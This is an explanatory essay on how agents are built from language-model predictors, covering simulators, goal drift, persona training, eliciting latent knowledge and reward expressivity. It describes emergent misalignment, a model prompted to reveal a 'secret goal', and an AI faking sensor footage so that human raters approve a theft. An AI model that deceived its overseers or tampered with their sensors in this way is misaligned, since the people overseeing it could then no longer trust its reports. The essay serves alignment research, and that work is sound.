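The Decision Transformer takes its command as a number, the target return, but a language model can take one in words, such as "You run a candle shop and want as much revenue as possible." A wrapper program can then have the model predict what this shopkeeper does next and carry out the predicted action.

To generate text, a program draws one token, which is a word or part of a word, from the language model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe two steps that make such a model into a dialogue agent. A program alternates the model's text with the user's, and it starts the conversation with a hidden prompt that describes a character and gives some sample dialogue. An agent that does more than talk also needs a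 way to act, so the full loop is:

1. Write a prompt that describes an agent, its goal and the commands it can use.
2. Have the model continue the text until it writes a command.
3. Carry out the command.
4. Add the result to the text and go back to step 2.

The wrapper no longer looks for the action with the highest expected score. It draws an action a from

P(a | description of the agent, goal G, h)

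where h is the history of commands and results so far. This formula has no U in it. The goal has moved from the wrapper's code into the text that the model reads, and no part of the wrapper checks whether an action serves it.

### An episode with five blocks

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to have language models stack simulated blocks. In one episode, the goal in the prompt was to build two towers of roughly equal height from blocks a to e. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, could measure the blocks, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. The prompt included a note about these errors and a hint that repeated measurements could help.

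The model restated the goal, wrote that it needed the heights first, and ended with a command to measure block a. The wrapper ran the command and added the reading, 9.65 cm, to the text. The model continued this way until it had one reading for each block: 5.26 cm for b, 10.17 cm for c, 10.29 cm for d and 11.32 cm for e. It then wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, and it built towers that weren't the best available.

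More readings would have helped. No block in this environment is taller than 10 cm, so the readings for c, d and e were all too high. Based on these readings, the best plan puts d and e in one tower and the rest in the other. Swapping d for c would make the shorter tower only 0.12 cm lower, far less than the typical error of a single reading. Averaging 16 readings per block would have cut that error to a quarter. The model had already written down the better strategy, but the loop has no step that compares strategies and picks the better one.

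### Authors, simulators and roles

Working out who is writing a document helps to predict its next line. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models predicting text sometimes infer approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced it, and that these inferences affect the text the models generate.

Andreas demonstrated the idea with a made-up encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements (A), some believe a different set (B), and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without any information about their authors. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by A authors, it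 produced A statements 89% of the time.

The network as a whole has no consistent beliefs, since its articles may contradict each other. Andreas concludes that it isn't an agent of any of the three types, but that the right internal state can make it act like one. He describes a 2017 experiment that provides similar evidence from real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favorable, and fixing the unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The intention to write a favorable or unfavorable review is much simpler than a goal that takes planning.

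In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to an ambitious person, a rival with the opposite ambition and a rock, and they aren't directed toward either person's goal. The essay calls the model a simulator, and calls the characters and processes in the text it generates simulacra. A simulacrum may pursue a goal for pages and then disappear when the scene changes.

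From this, janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limits of the predictor's own power. The argument combines Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. The second premise is harder to rely on when building an agent, because a model trained on a particular set of documents may predict some possible agents badly. But *Simulators* gives a reason to expect wide coverage, which is that language combines familiar words into new meanings, so a prompt can describe an agent that appears nowhere in the training data. For example, few documents describe a person who wants to count the sand on Boracay, but many involve counting, beaches or obsessions.

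Shanahan and colleagues describe the same behavior as role-play, closer to improvisation than to a scripted part. They illustrate it with the game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, while a language model gives answers that fit its earlier ones and settles on an object only when it has to name one. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a prompt narrows down the characters the model might be playing without fixing one, and each new line of the conversation can shift the range. The model can commit to an object by writing it in hidden notes, and a prompted agent can commit to a plan in the same way.

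In this account, the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones. Shanahan and colleagues add that if the character can send email, the difference between pursuing a goal and playing someone who pursues it starts to look "a little moot".

All three accounts are mainly about base models, which have learned only to predict text. Andreas makes claims that experiments can test about a model's internal states. The simulator and role-play accounts are mostly ways of describing a model, and they are useful if they help people predict its behavior correctly.

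### What a goal-seeker would do and what would work best

Suppose a model's training data describes many shopkeepers who sold candles to the same customers and wanted as much revenue as possible. Of these, 70% charged €10 because it is a round number, 20% charged €12 and 10% charged €15. An accurate predictor will give these probabilities for the next shopkeeper's price. A wrapper that samples a price from them will earn €1,006 a day on average, and one that always takes the most likely price will earn €1,000. The best price, €12, earns €1,080. The model may be able to forecast that 90 candles will sell at €12, but the wrapper hasn't prompted it for that forecast.

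A more accurate predictor would do no better, because such a shopkeeper would probably charge €10. *Simulators* argues more generally that the people in human text rarely act optimally for their goals, and that a better predictor doesn't necessarily predict better agents. Ambitious villains in fiction also tend to fail through overconfidence, so a model that is good at predicting stories may make an ambitious agent fail too.

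A builder can make a good price choice more likely by describing a more skillful agent, such as an economist who has studied the shop's customers. The prompt can also ask the agent to write out the likely revenue at each price before choosing, which amounts to running the original scoring loop in words. Both methods depend on how well the model predicts expert work.

It is less clear how far a predictor can exceed everyone in its training data. In *Simulators*, janus argues that the people in the data don't set a strict limit, because the model learns the regularities behind all their behavior. The essay's main example is the Decision Transformer, which found shortest paths after training on random walks, but only on a small graph. A more ordinary way to outperform the people in the data is to cancel out their mistakes. If 60% of the shopkeepers had charged €12 and the rest had chosen many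 different prices, a wrapper that always took the most likely price would be right every time. This doesn't work for the round number, because most of the shopkeepers made the same mistake.

An experiment with mazes shows how familiar patterns can distract an agent from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

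Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. A model that predicts what game players do would behave this way. The effect was small in the version without a door, where 97% of moves were still optimal.

The block-stacking study measured a different shortfall. An agent can do badly because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has, so Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness relative to ability:

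(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should allow 18 cm, and the model actually reaches 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. To estimate what a model could achieve, it was tested separately on each part of the task, such as measuring one block. A simulated agent then performed the whole task, doing each part as well as the model had in those tests.

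The tests covered eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task and three to five blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement still left a large gap.

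A model might behave this way if it were predicting a reasonably diligent helper. But Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurements.

Such training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, a person or program scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. Training on text instead raises the probability of whatever the author wrote next. If the score were the candle shop's revenue, reinforcement learning would shift probability from €10 to €12, whatever past shopkeepers had charged. According to *Simulators*, reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the agent's objective, while training on prediction generally doesn't.

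A model trained this way can outperform the people it learned from, but its outputs are no longer simply forecasts of what someone would do. The improvement also depends on which goals were scored in training. Developers can train the model on a wide range of tasks, rewarding success at whatever task the prompt sets, so that it gets better at pursuing stated goals in general. They still must choose the tasks and need some way to judge success.

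### Keeping to the goal

The prompt may state the goal only once, while the record of actions and results keeps growing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stick to their goal in a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, stated in the prompt, was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent could look up information and trade. It received emails and news articles that favored the other goal but never included an instruction to switch.

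The study's drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks when the agent is under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random variations each. With a prompt that only stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

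Even the forceful prompt often failed to keep the agent on its goal when it first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, though in the hardest runs it was slightly slow to sell the old ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

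This is unsurprising under the simulator account, because sixty-four quarters of profit-seeking trades are strong evidence that the trader cares about profit, and the prompt is only one piece of evidence against it. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, except that here the model treats its own actions as evidence about the agent's goal rather than about a hidden fact of the world.

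*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a forceful prompt and the profit goal, these models barely drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini, which think in text before they answer, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

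A model's record of its own past actions can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched right away, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

In a simulated emergency room, however, most of the models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the task was simpler, since the agents only had to sort a queue of patients.

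Goal drift is therefore a weakness of the loop, but its severity varies greatly with the model, the prompt and the task. A wrapper can reduce it by repeating the goal at every step or by starting a new transcript with a short summary of the situation. An agent that scores outcomes with a separate U doesn't have this problem, since a long history can't change the objective in its code.

### What a role changes inside the model

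If a model builds an internal picture of an agent's situation and goal, researchers should be able to find it. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to predict the contents of each grid square from the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B. The best network got about 70% of squares right, and its estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

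The model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded map. So the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. But with only four possible moves, some of these matches would happen by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

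These results support Andreas's first claim, that models represent an agent's situation, more strongly than the second, that these representations guide what the model does. When Arghal and colleagues directly altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered all layers at once.

A role might also change what the model itself treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical figures, including Charles Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. They applied it to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether.

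A prompt made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it barely changed how the model represented the false claims. Training on 300 examples of the character's answers also had little effect, moving the claims in Llama by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When the researchers had this model state one of the claims and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the claim 14% of the time.

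More intensive character training moved the claims by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. The largest shift was 0.28, for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. It came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it malicious in general.

The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, and the study concerns beliefs rather than goals. Still, it suggests that a prompt can give an agent a point of view without replacing the predictor's knowledge, which the construction requires if one predictor is to serve many agents. Training can change the predictor itself, so a heavily trained model may no longer be equally suited to every role.

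### From base model to assistant

A base model can already act as a simple assistant if the prompt contains examples of helpful conversations. Developers then train it further on conversations, rewarding helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this training mainly refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, called the Assistant. In this view, each training example affects the model's estimate of what kind of character the Assistant is.

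This would explain emergent misalignment. If training rewards the Assistant for secretly putting security flaws in code, malice becomes a more likely explanation of its behavior, and a malicious character would do other harmful things too. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions, and the trained model doesn't become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a sentence about hiding its secret goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that training had rewarded this goal, and conclude that the model took it from stories about AI.

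The Assistant's traits persist from one prompt to the next. When a user states a goal, the model predicts how the Assistant would respond, and for some goals it predicts a refusal. These traits can also affect whether the Assistant keeps to a goal it has accepted. In the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues found that messages caused more drift from the original goal when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty. An email about helping pension funds worked better than a blunt demand for profits. When Menon and colleagues added a user message that contradicted the goal in the original prompt, the GPT-5 models always kept to the original goal, but the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude mostly followed the user.

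The claim that a model will pursue any stated goal is truer of a base model than of a finished assistant. A base model will continue a story about a poisoner as readily as one about a nurse. An assistant is more selective, though it will still pursue some goals that many people would object to. In the emergency room simulation, the stated goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and critically ill patients could die while they waited. Most of the newer models kept to this goal even when pressed to treat the sickest patients first.

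A model that refuses to play an agent may still be able to predict what that agent would do. Emergent misalignment suggests that a fairly narrow set of training examples can bring out a very different character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's goal-directed behavior. The network might have no aims of its own and run the character as an operating system runs a program, or it might have aims and play the character to serve them.

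The trading and block-stacking studies tested only models that had been through this later training, so they can't show what the underlying predictor is like. A model could skip a measurement because it is predicting what an average helper would do, or because its training favored quick answers. Running a base model and the assistant trained from it on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations, although the base model might fail just because it is worse at using the commands.

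## Stating an objective in the predictor's own terms

A goal in a prompt is stated in words, and the language model has to work out what they refer to. A wrapper that scores outcomes needs a more exact definition of the goal, because it has to compute U from the predictor's output. The candle shop's predictor outputs the number of candles sold, so the owner can write U in one line. If it output video of the shop, the owner would also need a program that counts candles in video. If it output thousands of unlabeled numbers from inside a neural network, the owner wouldn't know which of them, if any, related to candles.

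Yudkowsky's 2015 article *Diamond maximizer*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a test case for this problem. The task is to specify a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an immensely powerful computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons.

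Yudkowsky chose diamonds as the goal because they can be defined exactly, which separates the difficulty of attaching a goal to a model of the world from the difficulty of specifying complicated human values. The problem assumes unlimited computing power, so search is not an obstacle. A simplified version also places the computer outside the world it acts on and leaves out Newcomb-like problems, but Yudkowsky counted even this version as unsolved.

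### Scoring what the sensors will show

The easiest objective to compute is one about the predictor's forecasts of its own sensors. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* applies this to AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. If that input comes from a webcam, the builder knows that the programs' outputs are forecasts of the webcam's signal, and can define U as the number of diamonds in the picture. But the agent could then get a high score by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures of diamonds.

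*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same failure in a more realistic design. An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a high rating.

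Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. If the footage looks the same, the ratings will be the same. The predictor is not wrong in either case, because its task was to forecast the footage.

Extra cameras would make faking harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors, but don't want to rely on sensors against plans far more sophisticated than any the people checking them could devise. They also think it's a bad sign if an owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

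How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. The candle shop's wrapper only chooses between three prices, and none of them makes the sales records false, so an objective about recorded revenue works as well as one about actual revenue. If the wrapper could also edit the shop's accounts, the two objectives would lead to very different actions.

### Finding diamonds inside the model

A predictor that correctly forecasts a faked picture must somehow take the fake into account. This suggests defining U on the predictor's internal variables, which may represent the real diamond's location. But no general rule extracts a count of diamonds from a program that predicts a webcam. In an extreme example from Arbital, the program predicts well by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilization works out what the webcam will show next. The number of diamonds might then be recorded only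 in that civilization's thoughts.

A builder could avoid this by dictating the form of the model. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not what is inside them. Every model their agent considers is a collection of simulated atoms. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. U counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. In a universe of indivisible atoms, U would correctly measure the amount of diamond.

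In our universe, the agent would eventually see evidence of nuclei and quantum effects, which none of its models can represent directly. Its best explanation would be a universe of indivisible atoms containing a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our universe.

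A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus. Arbital calls the search for a rule that makes this kind of identification "utility rebinding" and lists no candidate formula.

The problem can arise through ordinary learning, without any discoveries in physics. A practical model would represent an airplane wing as a shape when predicting lift and as atoms when predicting corrosion, and it might later find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A routine update could then break a U that reads a particular variable, even though the update made the predictor more accurate.

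### Translating from an old model to a new one

A partial proposal came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and properties in which a model represents the world. De Blanc's method translates each state of the new ontology into states of the old one and then applies the old U:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

Here s is a state in the new ontology, t is a state in the old one, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s translates to t. The new score is therefore an average of old scores.

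To find φ, a program also constructs a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts both until either model can be used in place of the other. If the program translates a state from the new ontology into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same forecast as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program measures any mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and looks for the translations with the smallest total divergence.

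De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best translation the program found in ten runs, with the resulting scores for two goals.

| New cell | Translates to | Score if the goal was old cell 4 | Score if the goal was old cell 3 |
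|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent in de Blanc's example wanted to stand at the right end, which was old cell 4. The translated goal sends it to the new right end, as most people would expect.

A goal of standing in old cell 3 is ambiguous in the longer corridor, because that cell was both third from the left and second from the right, and these are now different cells. The method favors the one that is second from the right. If the owner wanted the agent beside a door in the third cell from the left, that choice is wrong, and neither model contains the information needed to detect the mistake.

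De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of hidden states and takes too much computation for large ontologies.

Diamonds present the same kind of choice. People who defined carbon before anyone knew about neutrons had not decided whether to count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who knows about neutrons can write that. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee deserves the same moral concern as a person. We could understand chimpanzee brains perfectly and still not have settled that question. A translation rule therefore needs information about both the structure of the two models and what the owner cares about.

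### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* extends the difficulty to human values in general. People care about things like trees and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. In a mathematical model of a person's beliefs, these are latent (hidden) variables. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another model, and to define what "corresponds" means.

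Some variables that people care about seem to have a clear counterpart in the predictor's world model. Trees, for example, form a pattern that even an alien's world model would probably include, since examining one tree helps to predict others. But a person can also care about the happiness of ghosts, which probably correspond to nothing.

An AI could try to avoid the problem by asking people to rank possible worlds from pictures. But the pictures might not show a mass killing in a distant country. If people give low rankings only to worlds where the killings appear in the news, the AI may learn to prefer killings that go unreported. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but then they would have to foresee the consequences themselves.

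Wentworth describes the resulting dilemma. An AI that uses a person's own model of the world may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person's values depend on.

The first commenter on the essay objects to looking for a general formula that matches one model to another. People have sometimes found that something they valued doesn't exist, and the commenter thinks an AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases. That would help with the corridor, because the owner can explain why they chose cell 3. But the AI would first have to describe the new corridor in terms the owner understands.

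### Stating the objective in words

A builder could give the objective as a sentence, such as "make as much diamond as possible", and have a person or a language model judge how well each predicted outcome fits it. This deals with much of the problem of changing physics. People kept using the word "diamond" after physicists discovered the nucleus, and a good judge could also keep applying it as physics changes.

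Unsigned commenters on Arbital's page make a similar point. One calls the problem an artifact of the diamond example, where people are tempted to write down a model of the world and mark the diamonds in it. If a system learned the meaning of a word from experience, it could adjust that meaning in the same way when its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to counting type-6 objects by hand. The commenter still sees a real problem in getting agents to care about the outside world and not just their perceptions.

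However, a judge can only assess what the predictor shows it. Someone who fully understands the word "diamond" will still rate footage of a perfect fake highly. Judges also make mistakes when the evidence is complete. In Li and colleagues' robot test, a weaker judge often chose badly even when it saw the true outcomes.

Christiano and colleagues therefore want to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would add a "reporter", an extra network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. People would train it on simple cases where they know the right answer, hoping it would also answer truthfully in harder ones. The problem of making this work is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

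"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage.

| Case | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
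| Training: diamond plainly safe | Yes | Yes |
| Training: theft plainly visible | No | No |
| Later: theft hidden by a perfect fake | No | Yes |

A truthful reporter and a human simulator give identical answers in training, and so get identical scores, unless the labelers make mistakes. In that case the human simulator scores higher. If 10 out of 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect simulator of the labelers matches all 1,000, while a perfectly truthful reporter matches 990.

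Better training data would help up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. These labels would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss tricks that rely on physics nobody understands.

Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to locate each fact in the predictor's model. But if that model is large and strange enough, the translator could be more complicated than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, since a translator can reuse the predictor's work. They couldn't rule out that some version of this would succeed.

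The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a proposal based on pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter might still earn this reward by responding to some other difference between the two situations.

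The Alignment Research Center's later approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is to check why the predictor expects to see a diamond. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but for a different reason. A program that could detect this difference would flag the theft without having to work out what happened. Building one requires a precise definition of an explanation, which the group said it didn't yet have.

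All these counterexamples come from worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible-sounding predictor on which it would fail, however unlikely that predictor is. They have shown that the training score wouldn't reveal a human simulator, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

### Concepts that models may already have

One reply is that large models trained on human text already represent the concepts people use, so a builder only has to find them. Christiano and colleagues accept that language models may mostly use human concepts, but they also consider it possible that some of the models' reasoning is alien and has no short explanation, and that such reasoning will become more common as models surpass people.

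Experiments give the reply some support. Arghal and colleagues read a rough map of a maze from a model's internal activity, and Sturgeon and colleagues found a signal of truth there. But both teams trained their classifiers on examples where they knew the answer. If the truth classifier was partly responding to plausibility, it was close to making a human simulator's mistake. It is therefore easier to find a concept inside a model than to confirm that a classifier still reads it accurately when nobody can check the answer.

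Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the research organization LawZero, try to solve this through the training data. Their design records most text as claims by particular sources. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Whether the Earth really does so is a separate variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts.

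A wrapper can then query the predictor about whether a statement is true instead of what people would say about it. For the diamond maximizer, it could request the probability that a plan will produce more than a million tonnes of diamond. The wording of the statement would stay the same if the predictor's model of physics changed, although the predictor would relate it to different variables.

For this to work, the predictor's variable for "X is true" has to mean what we mean by those words. Bengio and colleagues expect the data to fix the meaning, because the variable must fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, and a variable with some hidden alternative meaning would generally explain these less compactly. They treat this as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing pairs of queries that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

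The separation should prevent the simplest error, in which the predictor reports popular opinion as fact. It is harder to rule out a variable that tracks what well-informed people would eventually conclude. Records of exposed frauds and corrected measurements include many cases in which people's first beliefs were wrong, but only cases that somebody discovered. They include no fakes that are never detected, so these records alone are not enough to distinguish "true" from "what people would conclude in the end".

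Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ELK is "not fully resolved", because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. They also give requirements for converting raw text into this form but don't provide a finished algorithm.

### Limits on what a reward can express

The usual type of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward, so some goals remain out of its reach even when the predictor's variables are fully labeled.

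One of their examples has the same structure as the following shop. The owner sets a price each morning and each afternoon, and wants exactly one discount a day, at either time. Let m and m′ be the morning's reward with and without a discount, and a and a′ the same for the afternoon. The totals are

acceptable days: m + a′ and m′ + a

unacceptable days: m + a and m′ + a′

Each pair adds up to m + m′ + a + a′, so the two acceptable days can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner picks.

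Abel and colleagues also describe a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such tasks aren't rare. When they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward.

The shop's owner can fix this by adding "there was a discount this morning" to the state, or by scoring the whole day at once. The loop's formula allows whole-day scoring because an outcome can be an entire history, so the limit matters mainly for planners that add up rewards step by step. The candle shop's rent is a similar case, since a reward for reaching €1,100 works only if the state includes the day's takings so far.

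Scoring histories doesn't help if the objective concerns what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose an owner wants an assistant that would refuse a bribe, but nobody ever offers one. An honest assistant and a corrupt one would produce the same history, so no U defined on histories can score the honest one higher. Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

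For any finite environment, a reasonably fast algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that there is none. But Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one reward that works in all of them. A builder who is unsure which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to choose a reward in advance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

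Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that take an agent twenty years to check each time. With a goal of the second kind, a wrapper that compared 1,000 plans one after another would need 20,000 years. Armstrong also assumes that the goal is measurable, and in a footnote sets aside the question of how an agent's symbols come to refer to things in the world. His argument therefore takes for granted that someone has already identified what represents diamonds in the model.

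### Objectives that remain hard to attach

Builders can already attach many useful objectives to a predictor, such as a shop's revenue or the height of a tower of blocks. People can check the measurement against what it measures, and the agent has few ways to interfere with either. The diamond in the vault is a harder case, because the agent's own plans may make the footage misleading.

The hardest objectives concern things that nobody will ever observe. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people you will never meet. If none of your choices affects them, your behavior can't show how much you care about them. You also couldn't correct an AI that was wrong about how they were doing. An accurate world model might contain that information, but the wrapper would need a reliable method for extracting it, and no one could label examples to train or test that method.

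When a concept itself no longer fits, as with ghosts or carbon-14, someone has to decide what the objective should now mean, because better access to the model won't settle what to score. A builder can leave that decision to the owner, but the system then has to recognize the problem and ask. Arbital points out that the difficulty can recur, since the system also needs a concept of "owner" that still fits after the change.

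## What an accurate predictor does not supply

An agent may perform badly even if its builder has stated the objective exactly, has a predictor that is accurate on ordinary data, and has enough compute to score thousands of plans. One reason is that choosing the plan with the highest predicted score selects partly for plans that the predictor scores too highly.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a predictor evaluates 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, and the random error in each estimate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The wrapper picks the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 3.2 on average. A longer search makes the effect larger, so the best of a million worthless plans looks worth about 4.9. Two decision analysts described this effect, the optimizer's curse, in a 2006 paper. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, the best of three worthless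 options looks worth 0.85 on average.

An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, depends only on which option someone picks. A wrapper choosing among 1,000 worthless plans loses nothing, whichever it picks. But if the builder adds a plan that is certain to be worth 2, the wrapper will almost always reject it, because about 23 of the worthless plans will have estimates above 2.

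The expected disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values differ more, as Smith and Winkler (2007) report in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the true values and the prediction errors follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage over an average plan is real.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate toward the value of a typical plan and moves unreliable estimates further. Suppose true values follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for plan A is 3, with a typical error of 2, and the estimate for plan B is 2, with a typical error of 0.5. The corrected values are

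plan A: 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.6

plan B: 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 1.6

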